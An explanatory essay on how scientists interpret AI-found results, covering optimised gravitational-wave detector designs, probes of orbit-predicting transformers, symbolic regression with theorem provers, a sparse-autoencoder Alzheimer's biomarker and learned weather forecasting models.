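After simplifying the designs, Krenn and colleagues found that those with very short cavities (pairs of mirrors that bounce light back and forth) would have unacceptable thermal noise from their mirror coatings. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 cm to 5 m and optimised the designs again. A longer cavity allows a wider beam, which averages the coatings' thermal motion over more of the mirror. The broadband design, meant for many kinds of source, still needs better coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies.

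A real mirror also never has exactly the specified reflectivity or mass. Krenn and colleagues changed one setting at a time by 1% or 0.1%, then readjusted the settings an operator could control, such as laser power and phase. Readjusting usually recovered most of the lost sensitivity, but some components would have to be made very precisely. In a harder test, they changed every setting at random by up to about 0.1%. Sensitivity fell, but they did not consider the loss unreasonable.

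These tests assume that operators can hold the detector at its working point. This requires controlling the positions and angles of many mirrors at once while light pushes on them, a problem Krenn and colleagues leave for later study. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a project page from Adhikari's group, lists missing sources of noise, including the control of mirror angles and the gravitational pull of moving ground and air. It also says that nobody has built any of the new layouts. A small prototype at Caltech's 40-metre laboratory could test the main physics of one of them.

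Another reason for people to look at the designs is that practical objections can be wrong. One of the imaginary Spanish detectors passed about 8 metres beneath a river, which would normally have disqualified it. Lanchares and colleagues inspected the site and found that the river was a shallow canal that is empty or nearly so all year, so they relaxed the rule for that site.

### Taking a design apart

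Krenn and colleagues explained three of the AI's detector designs, one each for the broadband, supernova and neutron-star targets. Spektrum's German article *Künstliche Intelligenz* therefore goes too far in stating that nobody understands why the AI's design works.

The first step was to remove parts. A program set each component's transmission to its highest or lowest value and kept the change if sensitivity barely fell. It did the same with the spaces between components. This removed most of the lasers and sources of squeezed light.

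The next steps required more knowledge of optics. Where a region of the grid carried plenty of laser light but almost no signal, the researchers replaced the whole region with an equivalent laser. They shortened long cavities and made the mirrors more reflective to compensate. Some short cavities only shifted the phase of the light, so a single mirror could replace each of them. The researchers then optimised the remaining settings again and looked for arrangements they recognised.

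The most unusual part of the broadband design is how light enters the arms. Voyager has one 152-watt laser shining on a central beam splitter. The new design has two 36-watt lasers that feed the arms from their far ends, and a beam splitter at the corner where the arms meet. The lasers are exactly out of step, so one wave's crests coincide with the other's troughs. A gravitational wave has opposite effects on the two arms, but because the beams are already opposite, the resulting signals have the same sign. A mirror closes one of the corner's two outputs and sends that light back towards the other, where the laser light cancels and the signals add.

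The design also removes much of the radiation-pressure noise. Random changes in the light's brightness push the mirrors, and the movement alters the light's phase, which also carries the signal. The outgoing light still contains the brightness changes, so measuring a suitable mixture of brightness and phase subtracts the disturbance. The mixture has to vary with frequency, and a 3 km cavity produces this variation. Physicists proposed this method, called variational readout, more than twenty years ago.

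Krenn and colleagues supported the explanation with further simulations, in which brightness fluctuations entering the detector barely reached the readout. They also found that, unlike in the older proposal, a little light leaks from the 3 km cavity back into the interferometer, and its pressure acts like a weak spring on the mirrors. The leak is evidently useful, because blocking it makes the detector 1.4 times less sensitive at 30 Hz.

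The supernova design depends on a 17-metre cavity with 10-gram mirrors, which are light enough for the laser beam to move easily. The cavity amplifies the signal about a thousandfold and the quantum noise only slightly. To test whether the mirrors' movement caused the amplification, Krenn and colleagues gave every mirror infinite mass in the simulator, and the amplification vanished.

To make the neutron-star design simple enough to explain, the researchers removed parts of it and accepted half the original sensitivity. If its average gain over tuned Voyager falls from 4.1 to about 2, the gain in observable volume falls from about 69-fold to about 9-fold. Their explanation covers only the simplified design, and the parts they removed account for most of the extra volume.

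No comparable account exists for the other 56 designs. Most of those that Krenn and colleagues examined use the same two-laser arrangement, so they are partly understood. But Micah Hanks, reporting on the paper in 2025, wrote that many of the tricks remained baffling.

### Three ways a computer can aid understanding

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, which Krenn wrote with other colleagues in 2022, considers what would count as understanding such a result and distinguishes three ways a computer can contribute.

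A computer can act as a microscope, showing people something they can't observe directly. For example, simulations of the virus that causes COVID-19 showed how sugars on its spike protein behave differently when the spike opens and closes. A computer can also be a source of inspiration, producing a surprising solution that gives people an idea. One search for quantum experiments found more entanglement (a quantum link between particles) than the researchers expected. They worked out the principle behind it and could then use it without a computer. Finally, a computer might be an agent of understanding, which generalises an idea and explains it itself. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues knew of no example of this.

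They propose a test based on teaching for the last of these. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the two separately about various situations. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the teacher has understood the theory. The student's answers matter because someone who has only memorised a lesson will struggle with a new situation. The test builds on de Regt's criterion that people should be able to see a theory's consequences without exact calculation.

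Urania could not be the teacher, because it outputs only a list of settings. It was a source of inspiration, and the physicists explained its designs. The test can still be applied to the physicists if they teach a student how the corner of the broadband design works. A referee might then ask the student what reversing the phase of one laser would do. A student who has understood the signs should answer that the laser light will now add up at the open output and the signals will cancel. If the referee asks for a remedy, the student might suggest moving the mirror behind the closed output by a quarter of a wavelength, which reverses the phase of the returning light.

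Krenn and colleagues have also applied the idea to a new problem, which is that keeping two separate lasers in step would be difficult with current technology. They suggest splitting one laser near the corner and steering each half into an arm with extra mirrors, which gives a layout close to a known type, the zero-area Sagnac interferometer. They recognised that the original arrangement resembles one the physicist Ronald Drever proposed decades ago. The later abstract's claim of "entirely new physics ideas" therefore seems overstated, at least for this part of the design. The leak and the supernova design's amplifier are more plausibly new, though both extend the known idea of an optical spring.

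So far, only the researchers who found the designs have explained them. A stricter test would be to teach the three explanations to physicists from another group and have them sketch a detector for a frequency range that Urania had not searched. Urania would then search that range, and comparing its designs with theirs would show how much of its advantage the physicists had learned to reproduce.

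### Searches that produce readable programs

In *ADAPT for Science* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote and revised programs that optimise the settings of simulated detectors. On eight layouts that the agents had not seen, the programs reached an average loss of 0.204 (lower is better), against 0.452 for the best conventional optimiser. In one example, the optimised settings shut off three branches of the layout almost completely, leaving a simpler detector.

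The agents' final optimiser is easier to understand than most of the detectors. It is a standard method, Adam, with a shorter memory of past steps and a rule that shrinks the steps as time runs out. The program multiplies each step by 0.05 + 0.95r², where r is the fraction of time remaining. The multiplier falls from 1 at the start to about 0.29 halfway through and 0.05 at the end, so the program explores widely at first and makes only fine adjustments later. Anyone can read the rule and try it on another problem.

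The designs might also be written as readable programs. *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024) describes a neural network trained to write short Python programs that each generate experiments for a family of quantum states. The GHZ states, for example, are a family with one state for each number of entangled particles. The program for this family takes the number N and returns the layout for N particles, so a physicist can see the pattern in the code and test it on larger cases. These programs cover tabletop quantum optics, but a similar program for gravitational-wave detectors might take a target frequency and return a layout. Its code would show which mirrors, masses and distances have to change as the target moves from colliding black holes to supernovae.

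## Looking inside models to see what they have learned

The physicists who explained three of Urania's detector designs could start from a layout of lasers and mirrors. A neural network is harder to explain because whatever it has learned is spread across millions or billions of trained numbers. Researchers can examine the network's internal activity, or give it new tasks and study its mistakes. They can also use a different kind of program that outputs a formula people can read.

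### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rules predicted where the planets would be, but they didn't explain the ellipses and applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling apples. Both accounts predict planetary positions well, so accurate predictions alone don't show which one a forecaster is using.

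*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system was represented by a sequence of positions, spaced a week or six months apart, and the network had to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position, even in solar systems it was not trained on. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was still about a thousand times smaller than that from assuming the planets had not moved.

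Someone who sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 might continue with 8, by doubling, or with 7, by adding 1, then 2, then 3. Both rules fit, so the choice shows which kind of rule the person prefers. Inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should prefer rules based on a planet's position, its velocity and the masses involved, which together make up the planet's state in that theory.

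Vafa and colleagues tested for this preference with an "inductive bias probe". They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with a different simple function of the state to predict in each dataset. They fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for other orbits. If the network recognised states, each copy would make nearly the same prediction for two orbits in nearly the same state. Instead, the copies made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

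Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant and r is the distance between masses m₁ and m₂. For each of five samples of solar systems, they then searched for a formula that reproduced the network's predictions. They got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

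A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, because a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit even though the Sun pulls harder on the heavy one. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two true force values from each test orbit, so that it had to work out only how the force changed with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and again recovered a wrong law. To check that the task was possible, they gave the true states to a very simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions on all five samples.

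In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on move sequences from the board game Othello, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. This suggests that the networks had learned little more about the board than they needed to predict a legal move.

### Why the network missed the law

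Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and given the network an arbitrary label for each bin. The network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly. Without a reliable map of distances, it could hardly represent a force that depends on them.

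Liu and colleagues trained new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the training inputs so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. They then used linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity using a weighted sum. In networks given the last 100 positions, the probes estimated the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). In networks given only the last two positions, the probes estimated the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

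Newton's mechanics explains why two positions can be enough. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δt)².

A network that is given only two of a planet's positions can't predict the next one by extending a long curve. The most direct way to predict it is to compute the planet's acceleration, which is the force on the planet divided by its mass.

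The networks given a longer stretch of each orbit predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. Someone who chose between these networks by accuracy alone would therefore pick Kepler's account over Newton's.

This result is weaker than it may appear. Liu and colleagues gave every star in their simulations the same gravitational strength. In the original study, the stars' masses varied tenfold, and two positions are not enough to tell a heavy star from a light one. Limiting the network to two positions also builds in part of Newton's theory, since a researcher facing an unknown law would not know how much of the past matters.

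The orbit study applies most directly to networks that learn only from measurements, including those that predict protein structures, for which the tests with altered binding pockets raised a similar concern. It is weaker evidence about language models, whose training data includes physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from mid-2025 some orbits with a few force values, without saying that the values were forces, and the models mostly estimated the remaining values poorly. Today's models are far stronger and can write programs to fit the numbers.

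### Programs that output a formula

Symbolic regression avoids the problem of interpreting a network. The program takes a table of measurements and a list of operations, such as +, ×, ÷ and √, and searches for a fairly short formula that fits the measurements. People can read the formula, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that many formulas may fit a small or noisy dataset equally well.

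Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, tried to solve this by adding a second test. Their system, AI-Descartes, uses symbolic regression to produce candidate formulas. It then uses a theorem prover to check whether each candidate follows from a list of accepted laws, called the background theory. If a candidate doesn't follow, the system measures how far its predictions are from those of a formula that does.

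One example was Kepler's third law, which relates the orbital period p of two bodies to the distance d between them and their masses m₁ and m₂. The law is p = √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)) when p is in years, d is in multiples of the Earth–Sun distance, and the masses are in solar masses.

Symbolic regression on data from the solar system found that a planet's orbital period p is proportional to √(d³), where d is its distance from the Sun. This formula matched every measurement to within 0.7%, even though it leaves out mass. The omission made almost no difference because all the planets orbit the same Sun, and even Jupiter adds only about a thousandth to the total mass. But the formula fails for two stars like the Sun that orbit each other at the Earth–Sun distance. It gives a period of one year, while the correct period is √½ of a year, or about 258 days.

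AI-Descartes can detect an omission in a formula by extending the range of one quantity tenfold and checking whether the formula's predictions diverge from the theory. Symbolic regression found better candidate formulas when given data on pairs of stars, whose masses are comparable.

| Candidate for p (scaled units) | Largest error against the data | Largest error against the theory |
|---|---|---|
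| 1/(d²m₁²) + 1/(dm₂²) − m₁³m₂² + √(0.4787d³/m₂ + d²m₂²) | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| (√(d³) + m₁³m₂/√d)/√(m₁ + m₂) | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 0.08% |

The formula that fits the data best is the furthest from the theory, probably because its extra terms fit measurement errors. The last formula is Kepler's law except for the number 0.9967, which should be 1, so even this formula does not strictly follow from the theory.

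### Deriving Kepler's third law

For circular orbits, the law follows from Newton's theory in four steps. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances of the two bodies from their common centre of mass, so that d = d₁ + d₂.

1. The centre of mass is the point where m₁d₁ = m₂d₂, which gives d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂).
2. Gravity supplies the force that keeps the second body on its circle, so Gm₁m₂/d² = m₂d₂w², where w is the angular speed.
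3. Substituting for d₂ and cancelling gives w² = G(m₁ + m₂)/d³.
4. One orbit takes p = 2π/w, so p² = 4π²d³/(G(m₁ + m₂)).

The masses enter the sum in the first step because both bodies move around a shared centre, so someone who has followed the derivation can say when it is safe to ignore the planet's mass. They can also predict that if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the second step would have d³ in place of d², and p² would grow as d⁴. They could not get either answer from a table of planets, even with a formula that fits it well.

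The derivation verifies the law, but only measurements can validate it, since Newton's premises might have been false. Another of Cornelio and colleagues' examples shows that the two kinds of evidence also fail in different ways. In 1918 the chemist Irving Langmuir measured how much methane sticks to the mineral mica at different pressures. The best simple formula from symbolic regression was within 5% of every measurement, while the formula derived from Langmuir's theory was off by as much as 13%. But at very low pressures, the symbolic regression formula predicts that a negative amount of gas sticks to the surface.

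For isobutane on another material, the formula derived from Langmuir's simplest theory was off by up to 51%. That theory assumes that all the places where a molecule can stick are alike. Symbolic regression found a formula that was within 10% of every measurement and that matches a version of the theory with two kinds of place. The simplest theory's poor fit was therefore a good reason to doubt that assumption, even though every step of the derivation was correct.

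### Using data and theory in one search

AI-Descartes uses the background theory only after it has produced candidate equations from the data. A later system, AI-Hilbert, uses the data and the theory together from the start. *Evolving scientific discovery by unifying data and background knowledge with AI Hilbert* explains that the system searches for a polynomial equation that fits the data and can be built from the theory.

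The system also returns a certificate, which consists of the polynomials by which to multiply each premise so that the results add up to the new law. Suppose the premises are x − y = 0 and y − 3 = 0, and the proposed law is x² − 9 = 0. The certificate is to multiply both premises by x + 3, because

(x + 3)(x − y) + (x + 3)(y − 3) = x² − 9.

Anyone can expand the brackets to check this. As with the factors of 2,021, it doesn't matter how the program found the answer.

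For Kepler's third law, AI-Hilbert received the correct premises and a false one. The false premise was a formula that AI-Descartes had proposed for planets around other stars, and it ignores the planet's mass. AI-Hilbert used the data to reject this formula and arrived at exactly the third law.

AI-Hilbert has trouble with theories that involve derivatives or integrals, which people must first rewrite as polynomials. Large searches also take a lot of computing time. To derive a formula for the power of gravitational waves, the program took about four hours to write down the problem, which had more than 400,000 candidate terms, and under seven seconds to solve it.

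Both systems rediscovered known laws using premises supplied by people. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025) describes a third system, AI-Noether, that looks for missing premises. When given Kepler's third law and all the premises except the law of gravity, it identified the law of gravity as the missing one. This resembles Newton's step from Kepler's laws to gravity, except that AI-Noether was given most of Newton's other ideas.

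Derivation is much harder to use outside physics. Cornelio and colleagues note in their 2025 review that theories in biology are less formal and depend more on context, so a program has few exact premises to work from. Biologists who want to learn from a successful model usually have to look inside it.

### A signal for Alzheimer's disease in blood

One tool for looking inside a model is the sparse autoencoder. When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. Each number usually helps represent many different things, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large set of patterns, called features, and rewrites each list as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers look at which inputs make a feature active and try to name what those inputs have in common.

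In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, reported using this method on a model called Pleiades. Prima Mente, a neuroscience company and Goodfire customer, had trained Pleiades on human DNA and on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects how active genes are. It then added a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire says that the model might have been using a huge number of signals, and that Prima Mente had to narrow them down before testing any in the laboratory.

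Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to changes in methylation, so the researchers expected methylation to be the main signal. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

Fragment length plausibly reflects how a cell packed its DNA. In a cell, DNA winds around clusters of proteins, with about 147 DNA letters around each cluster and a short linker between clusters. When a cell dies, enzymes tend to cut the linkers, so many fragments are about 167 letters long. Unusually short fragments may be a sign of abnormal packing.

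Goodfire then tested the idea without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measures. They repeatedly resampled the training data, kept the 11 measures selected at least 90% of the time, and combined them in a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of measurements.

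The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. The test used 25 people from a separate group, who differed from the Oxford group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. The researchers scored each model by the chance that it would rank a random patient above a random healthy person, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Measures used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
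|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result for fragment length is promising, but the intervals are wide and overlap a lot. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the score by 1/12, or about 0.08. The combined model's score of 0.84 is also probably slightly too high, because the researchers tried several combinations on the same 25 people. When they applied the final model to people with Parkinson's disease, it did no better than chance (0.51), which suggests that it does not simply detect any brain disease.

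### Whether the model uses the signal

A researcher can give a feature a convincing name and still be wrong about what the model does with it. A feature that seems to track fragment length might instead respond to something that tends to accompany short fragments. The model might also represent length without using it. Vafa and colleagues make this criticism of ordinary probes, which find information in a network but can't show which information the network relies on. Length would be easy to find in Pleiades anyway, since a network that reads a fragment letter by letter has to keep track of its position.

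Goodfire partly answered this with gradient attribution, which calculates how much the classifier's output would change if a feature became very slightly stronger or weaker. This is better evidence than a correlation because it measures the feature's effect on the output. But removing a feature altogether may have a different effect from changing it slightly.

A more direct test would be to set the nine features to zero, run the classifier again and see whether it still recognises patients. For comparison, researchers could switch off nine other features that are equally active. They could also set the original nine to the values they would have for longer fragments and see whether the diagnosis changes as predicted. The physicists used the same approach when they gave every mirror infinite mass in a simulator. Interventions can mislead too, because switching off a feature may put the network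 in a state that never occurs naturally, or another feature may take over its role.

Testing the idea without the model avoids these difficulties. Researchers can check whether the 11 measures of fragment length distinguish new patients from healthy people without knowing how Pleiades works internally. This is the more useful test for a biologist, since even a misreading of the network could lead to a real signal. A hospital that wanted to use Pleiades itself would also need the interventions, because a simpler model's success doesn't show that Pleiades works the same way.

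Neither test would explain why the disease should change the length of DNA fragments, or rule out a cause unrelated to the disease. For instance, white blood cells that burst in a stored sample release long pieces of DNA, so the lengths could differ because clinics handled the samples differently. Goodfire acknowledges that the signal might come from how the data were collected, and a larger group of patients is now being studied. It would help if the new samples from patients and healthy people had all been stored and processed the same way.

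### Choosing an inductive bias

The orbit study might suggest that researchers should build the right physics into their networks. Physicists have considered the risks of doing so in a series of articles on standards for machine learning, introduced by *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026). One of these articles, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026), argues that inductive bias, a preference for some rules over others, is unavoidable. Without it, a system would have no reason to continue 1, 2, 4 with any particular number. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich attribute transformers' apparent ability to learn almost anything to a bias towards simple patterns, which are common in text, images and physical measurements.

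Researchers can therefore choose which bias to use, but they can't avoid using one. A network that must obey a known symmetry needs fewer examples, but it can't detect violations of it. For instance, a network designed to treat all directions in space alike will miss a force that is stronger in one direction. Grosso and colleagues suggest that physicists can instead encourage a symmetry during training without enforcing it. AI-Descartes involves a similar choice, because requiring every formula to follow from Newton's theory would have excluded relativity. Cornelio and colleagues gave it measurements from atomic clocks and had it compare the resulting formulas with both theories. The formulas were incompatible with Newton's theory.

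Physicists can let a well-tested network sort particle collisions without explaining each decision. They need an explanation when a network reports something unexpected, because an unusual group of collisions could come from a new particle or from a faulty detector.

Unexpected results are also the hardest to interpret with these methods. Vafa and colleagues had to specify Newton's mechanics before they could test for it, and Liu and colleagues had to know about forces to design a probe for them. Goodfire's sparse autoencoder did not need a list of signals in advance, but people could name the nine features because they already knew how to measure fragment length. If a network had learned a quantity that no scientist had defined, a sparse autoencoder might isolate it as a feature, but researchers would still have to work out what it was.

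## Weather forecasts and climate projections

Weather forecasters can rely on a neural network without knowing what it has learned, because they find out within days whether its forecasts were right. A centre that issues a five-day forecast twice a day can score about 730 forecasts a year. Climate scientists are building similar networks to simulate a warmer world, but the only direct test of a projection for 2080 is to wait until 2080, and people will have acted on it by then. *Headlines and inside stories* (Schneider, 2026) gives the example of storm drains, which engineers build now for the extreme rainfall of later decades.

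### Learning from past weather

A traditional forecasting model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for its motion, heat and moisture. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, which takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. For a longer forecast, the network takes its own prediction as the next input. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps needs 40 steps but still takes far less computing than solving the equations.

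The network learns from about 40 years of past weather. Nobody has measured the whole atmosphere at once, so meteorologists reconstruct it by combining observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. They call the result an analysis. The usual training set, ERA5, is a consistent series of analyses from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF trained the ensemble version of its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on more recent analyses. AIFS often outperforms the physics-based system, but it still depends on that system for its training data and for the analysis that starts each new forecast.

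### How forecasters score a model

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. If a model's temperature forecasts for four days are off by 1, −1, 3 and −1 °C, the squared errors average 3 and the RMSE is √3, or about 1.7 °C. A skill score compares the model's RMSE with that of a reference forecast, such as one that repeats the previous day's temperature. If the reference is off by 2, −4, 4 and 0 °C, its RMSE is 3 °C, and the model's skill is 1 − √3/3, or about 0.42. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one with the same RMSE as the reference has a skill of 0.

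A model can lower its RMSE by making less realistic forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on only one of two towns, with each equally likely. A forecaster could name one town, split the rain between the two, or issue an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represent the possible outcomes.

| Forecast | RMSE (of the average, for ensembles) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm in one town, chosen at random | 14.1 mm | 10 mm |
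| 10 mm in both towns | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| Half the ensemble has the storm in one town, half in the other | 10 mm | 5 mm |
| Half the ensemble has 20 mm in both towns, half has none in either | 10 mm | 5 mm |

If 20 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, each equally likely, forecasting 10 mm for both gives a lower RMSE over many such cases than picking one town, even though 10 mm in both is certain not to happen. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to blur a storm whose position is uncertain.

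The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is better suited to ensembles. It is the average distance between the forecasts and the actual value, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. Lower scores are better, so the subtraction rewards an ensemble for spreading out when the outcome is uncertain. If half the ensemble puts the storm in one town and half in the other, the forecasts for either town are on average 10 mm from the actual value and 10 mm from each other, so the score is 10 − 5 = 5 mm. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network trained on CRPS can keep several sharp possibilities instead of averaging them.

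The last forecast in the table scores just as well, although the storm cannot hit both towns. Forecasters calculate CRPS separately for each place and quantity, so a forecast can score well even if its predictions for different places or quantities are inconsistent. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by using a small set of random numbers to adjust their whole network, so each random change affects the entire map at once.

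### The record of AIFS

ECMWF has run its AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since 25 February 2025, and added the ensemble version on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS was more accurate than the physics-based model for most quantities, with errors typically 5–15% lower in forecasts several days ahead. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to between half a day and a day of extra warning. AIFS also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones much more accurately but tended to underestimate their strength.

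ECMWF (2026) introduced version 2 of AIFS on 12 May. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its errors in wave height are about 10% lower than those of the new physics-based model. Version 2 also corrects a fault in how the earlier version simulated the Hadley circulation, the rising of air near the equator and its sinking in the subtropics. The earlier version's vertical winds were too strong at the top of the atmosphere. Correcting them did not directly improve the scores, so anyone who looked only at the scores could have missed the fault.

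ECMWF accepted slightly worse scores to make its forecasts more realistic. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (2026), Chantry, Clare and colleagues report that the single-forecast version became less smooth and its RMSE rose a little, but they consider it more useful. Physical limits, such as the fact that rainfall can't be negative, can improve scores. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that building such limits into the network substantially improved its rain forecasts.

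When ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system that produces the analyses AIFS starts from, the old AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground grew by up to 20%. Fine-tuning on several months of the new data removed most of this increase. In the Arctic, where the upgrade had changed the treatment of snow on sea ice, errors measured against the analyses were still up to 30% larger than before. Measured against observations, the AIFS ensemble was still generally more accurate there than the physics-based model.

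### Removing the strongest storms

Meteorologists call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but so rare that the historical record does not contain one. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created artificial gray swans for *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by training versions of a network called FourCastNet on different selections of weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had no examples containing a cyclone of Category 3 or above, and others lacked such cyclones only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all in Category 5, the strongest category.

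All versions of FourCastNet were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms. The versions trained without strong cyclones in only one ocean had some success forecasting the storms there, so FourCastNet could apply what it had learned from storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same kind of transfer in forecasts of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

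A failure like this barely changes the global score because cyclones cover so little of the planet. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, cite an estimate of about 0.5% of grid points. If squared errors at those points started at the global average and then doubled, the global RMSE would rise by only about 0.25%. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* found that physics-based models still did better when the weather broke records, which is when people most need a warning.

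### Disturbances with known effects

Meteorologists can also test whether a network responds correctly to a disturbance that physicists already understand. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei. They started from average conditions, which never occur on any one day, and added a steady source of heat in the tropics. The network produced the pattern of winds and pressure that theory predicts near the heating, as well as large waves that spread towards the poles. In another of their four experiments, a weak low-pressure system grew into a hurricane, but it did not do so when they removed all the moisture from the air.

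These results are hard to explain if the network only recalls past weather maps. This kind of evidence was missing for the protein models that left ATP in an altered binding site. But a network that responds correctly to one disturbance can still respond wrongly to another, as Tobias Selz and George Craig found when they made the disturbances extremely small.

In physics-based models, a tiny error grows very fast at first, through small-scale processes such as thunderstorms, and then spreads to larger scales. The smaller the error, the faster it initially grows. This is the butterfly effect, and it limits how much forecasters can gain from better measurements. Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce this effect, and in 2026 that other learned models with quite different designs don't either. In Pangu-Weather, errors grow at the same moderate rate whatever their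 size. If errors always doubled in two days, making the initial error about a thousand times smaller would allow ten more doublings and extend a forecast by 20 days. In a physics-based model, rapid early growth would cancel most of that gain.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, looked for the cause by training networks to predict the weather backwards in time. A network trained on ERA5 had useful skill for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Backward prediction should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences, and reversing them makes small errors grow rapidly.

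Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. To test this, they used a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at very short intervals showed something like the butterfly effect, and their backward predictions blew up as they should. But they were about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables than networks trained only on those variables, at longer intervals.

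Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It has four networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With one-hour steps, the growth of small errors was much closer to that in a physics-based model, but forecasts had useful skill for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days with 24-hour steps. Some of this loss may come from running the network 24 times as often, since every step can add an error. The results from the simplified atmosphere are better evidence of the trade-off because the researchers could add the fast variables without changing the step length.

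So a network probably forecasts next week's weather better because it lacks the butterfly effect, much as the orbit networks predicted more accurately by fitting ellipses than by computing forces. But anyone who used it to study how far ahead weather can be predicted would get the wrong answer.

### Improvements in newer models

Ensemble networks have largely solved the problem of blurring. Chen and colleagues examined four and found that three, including AIFS, had realistic amounts of wind energy at both large and small scales, but the energy did not move from small scales to large ones as it should. The fourth, NeuralGCM, solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for the rest. It reproduced this transfer but had too little energy at small scales.

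Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models still miss the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence for this comes mainly from NeuralGCM, because the other three ensembles started with nearly as much small-scale variation as the atmosphere allows. All the forecasts began on the same day in June 2021.

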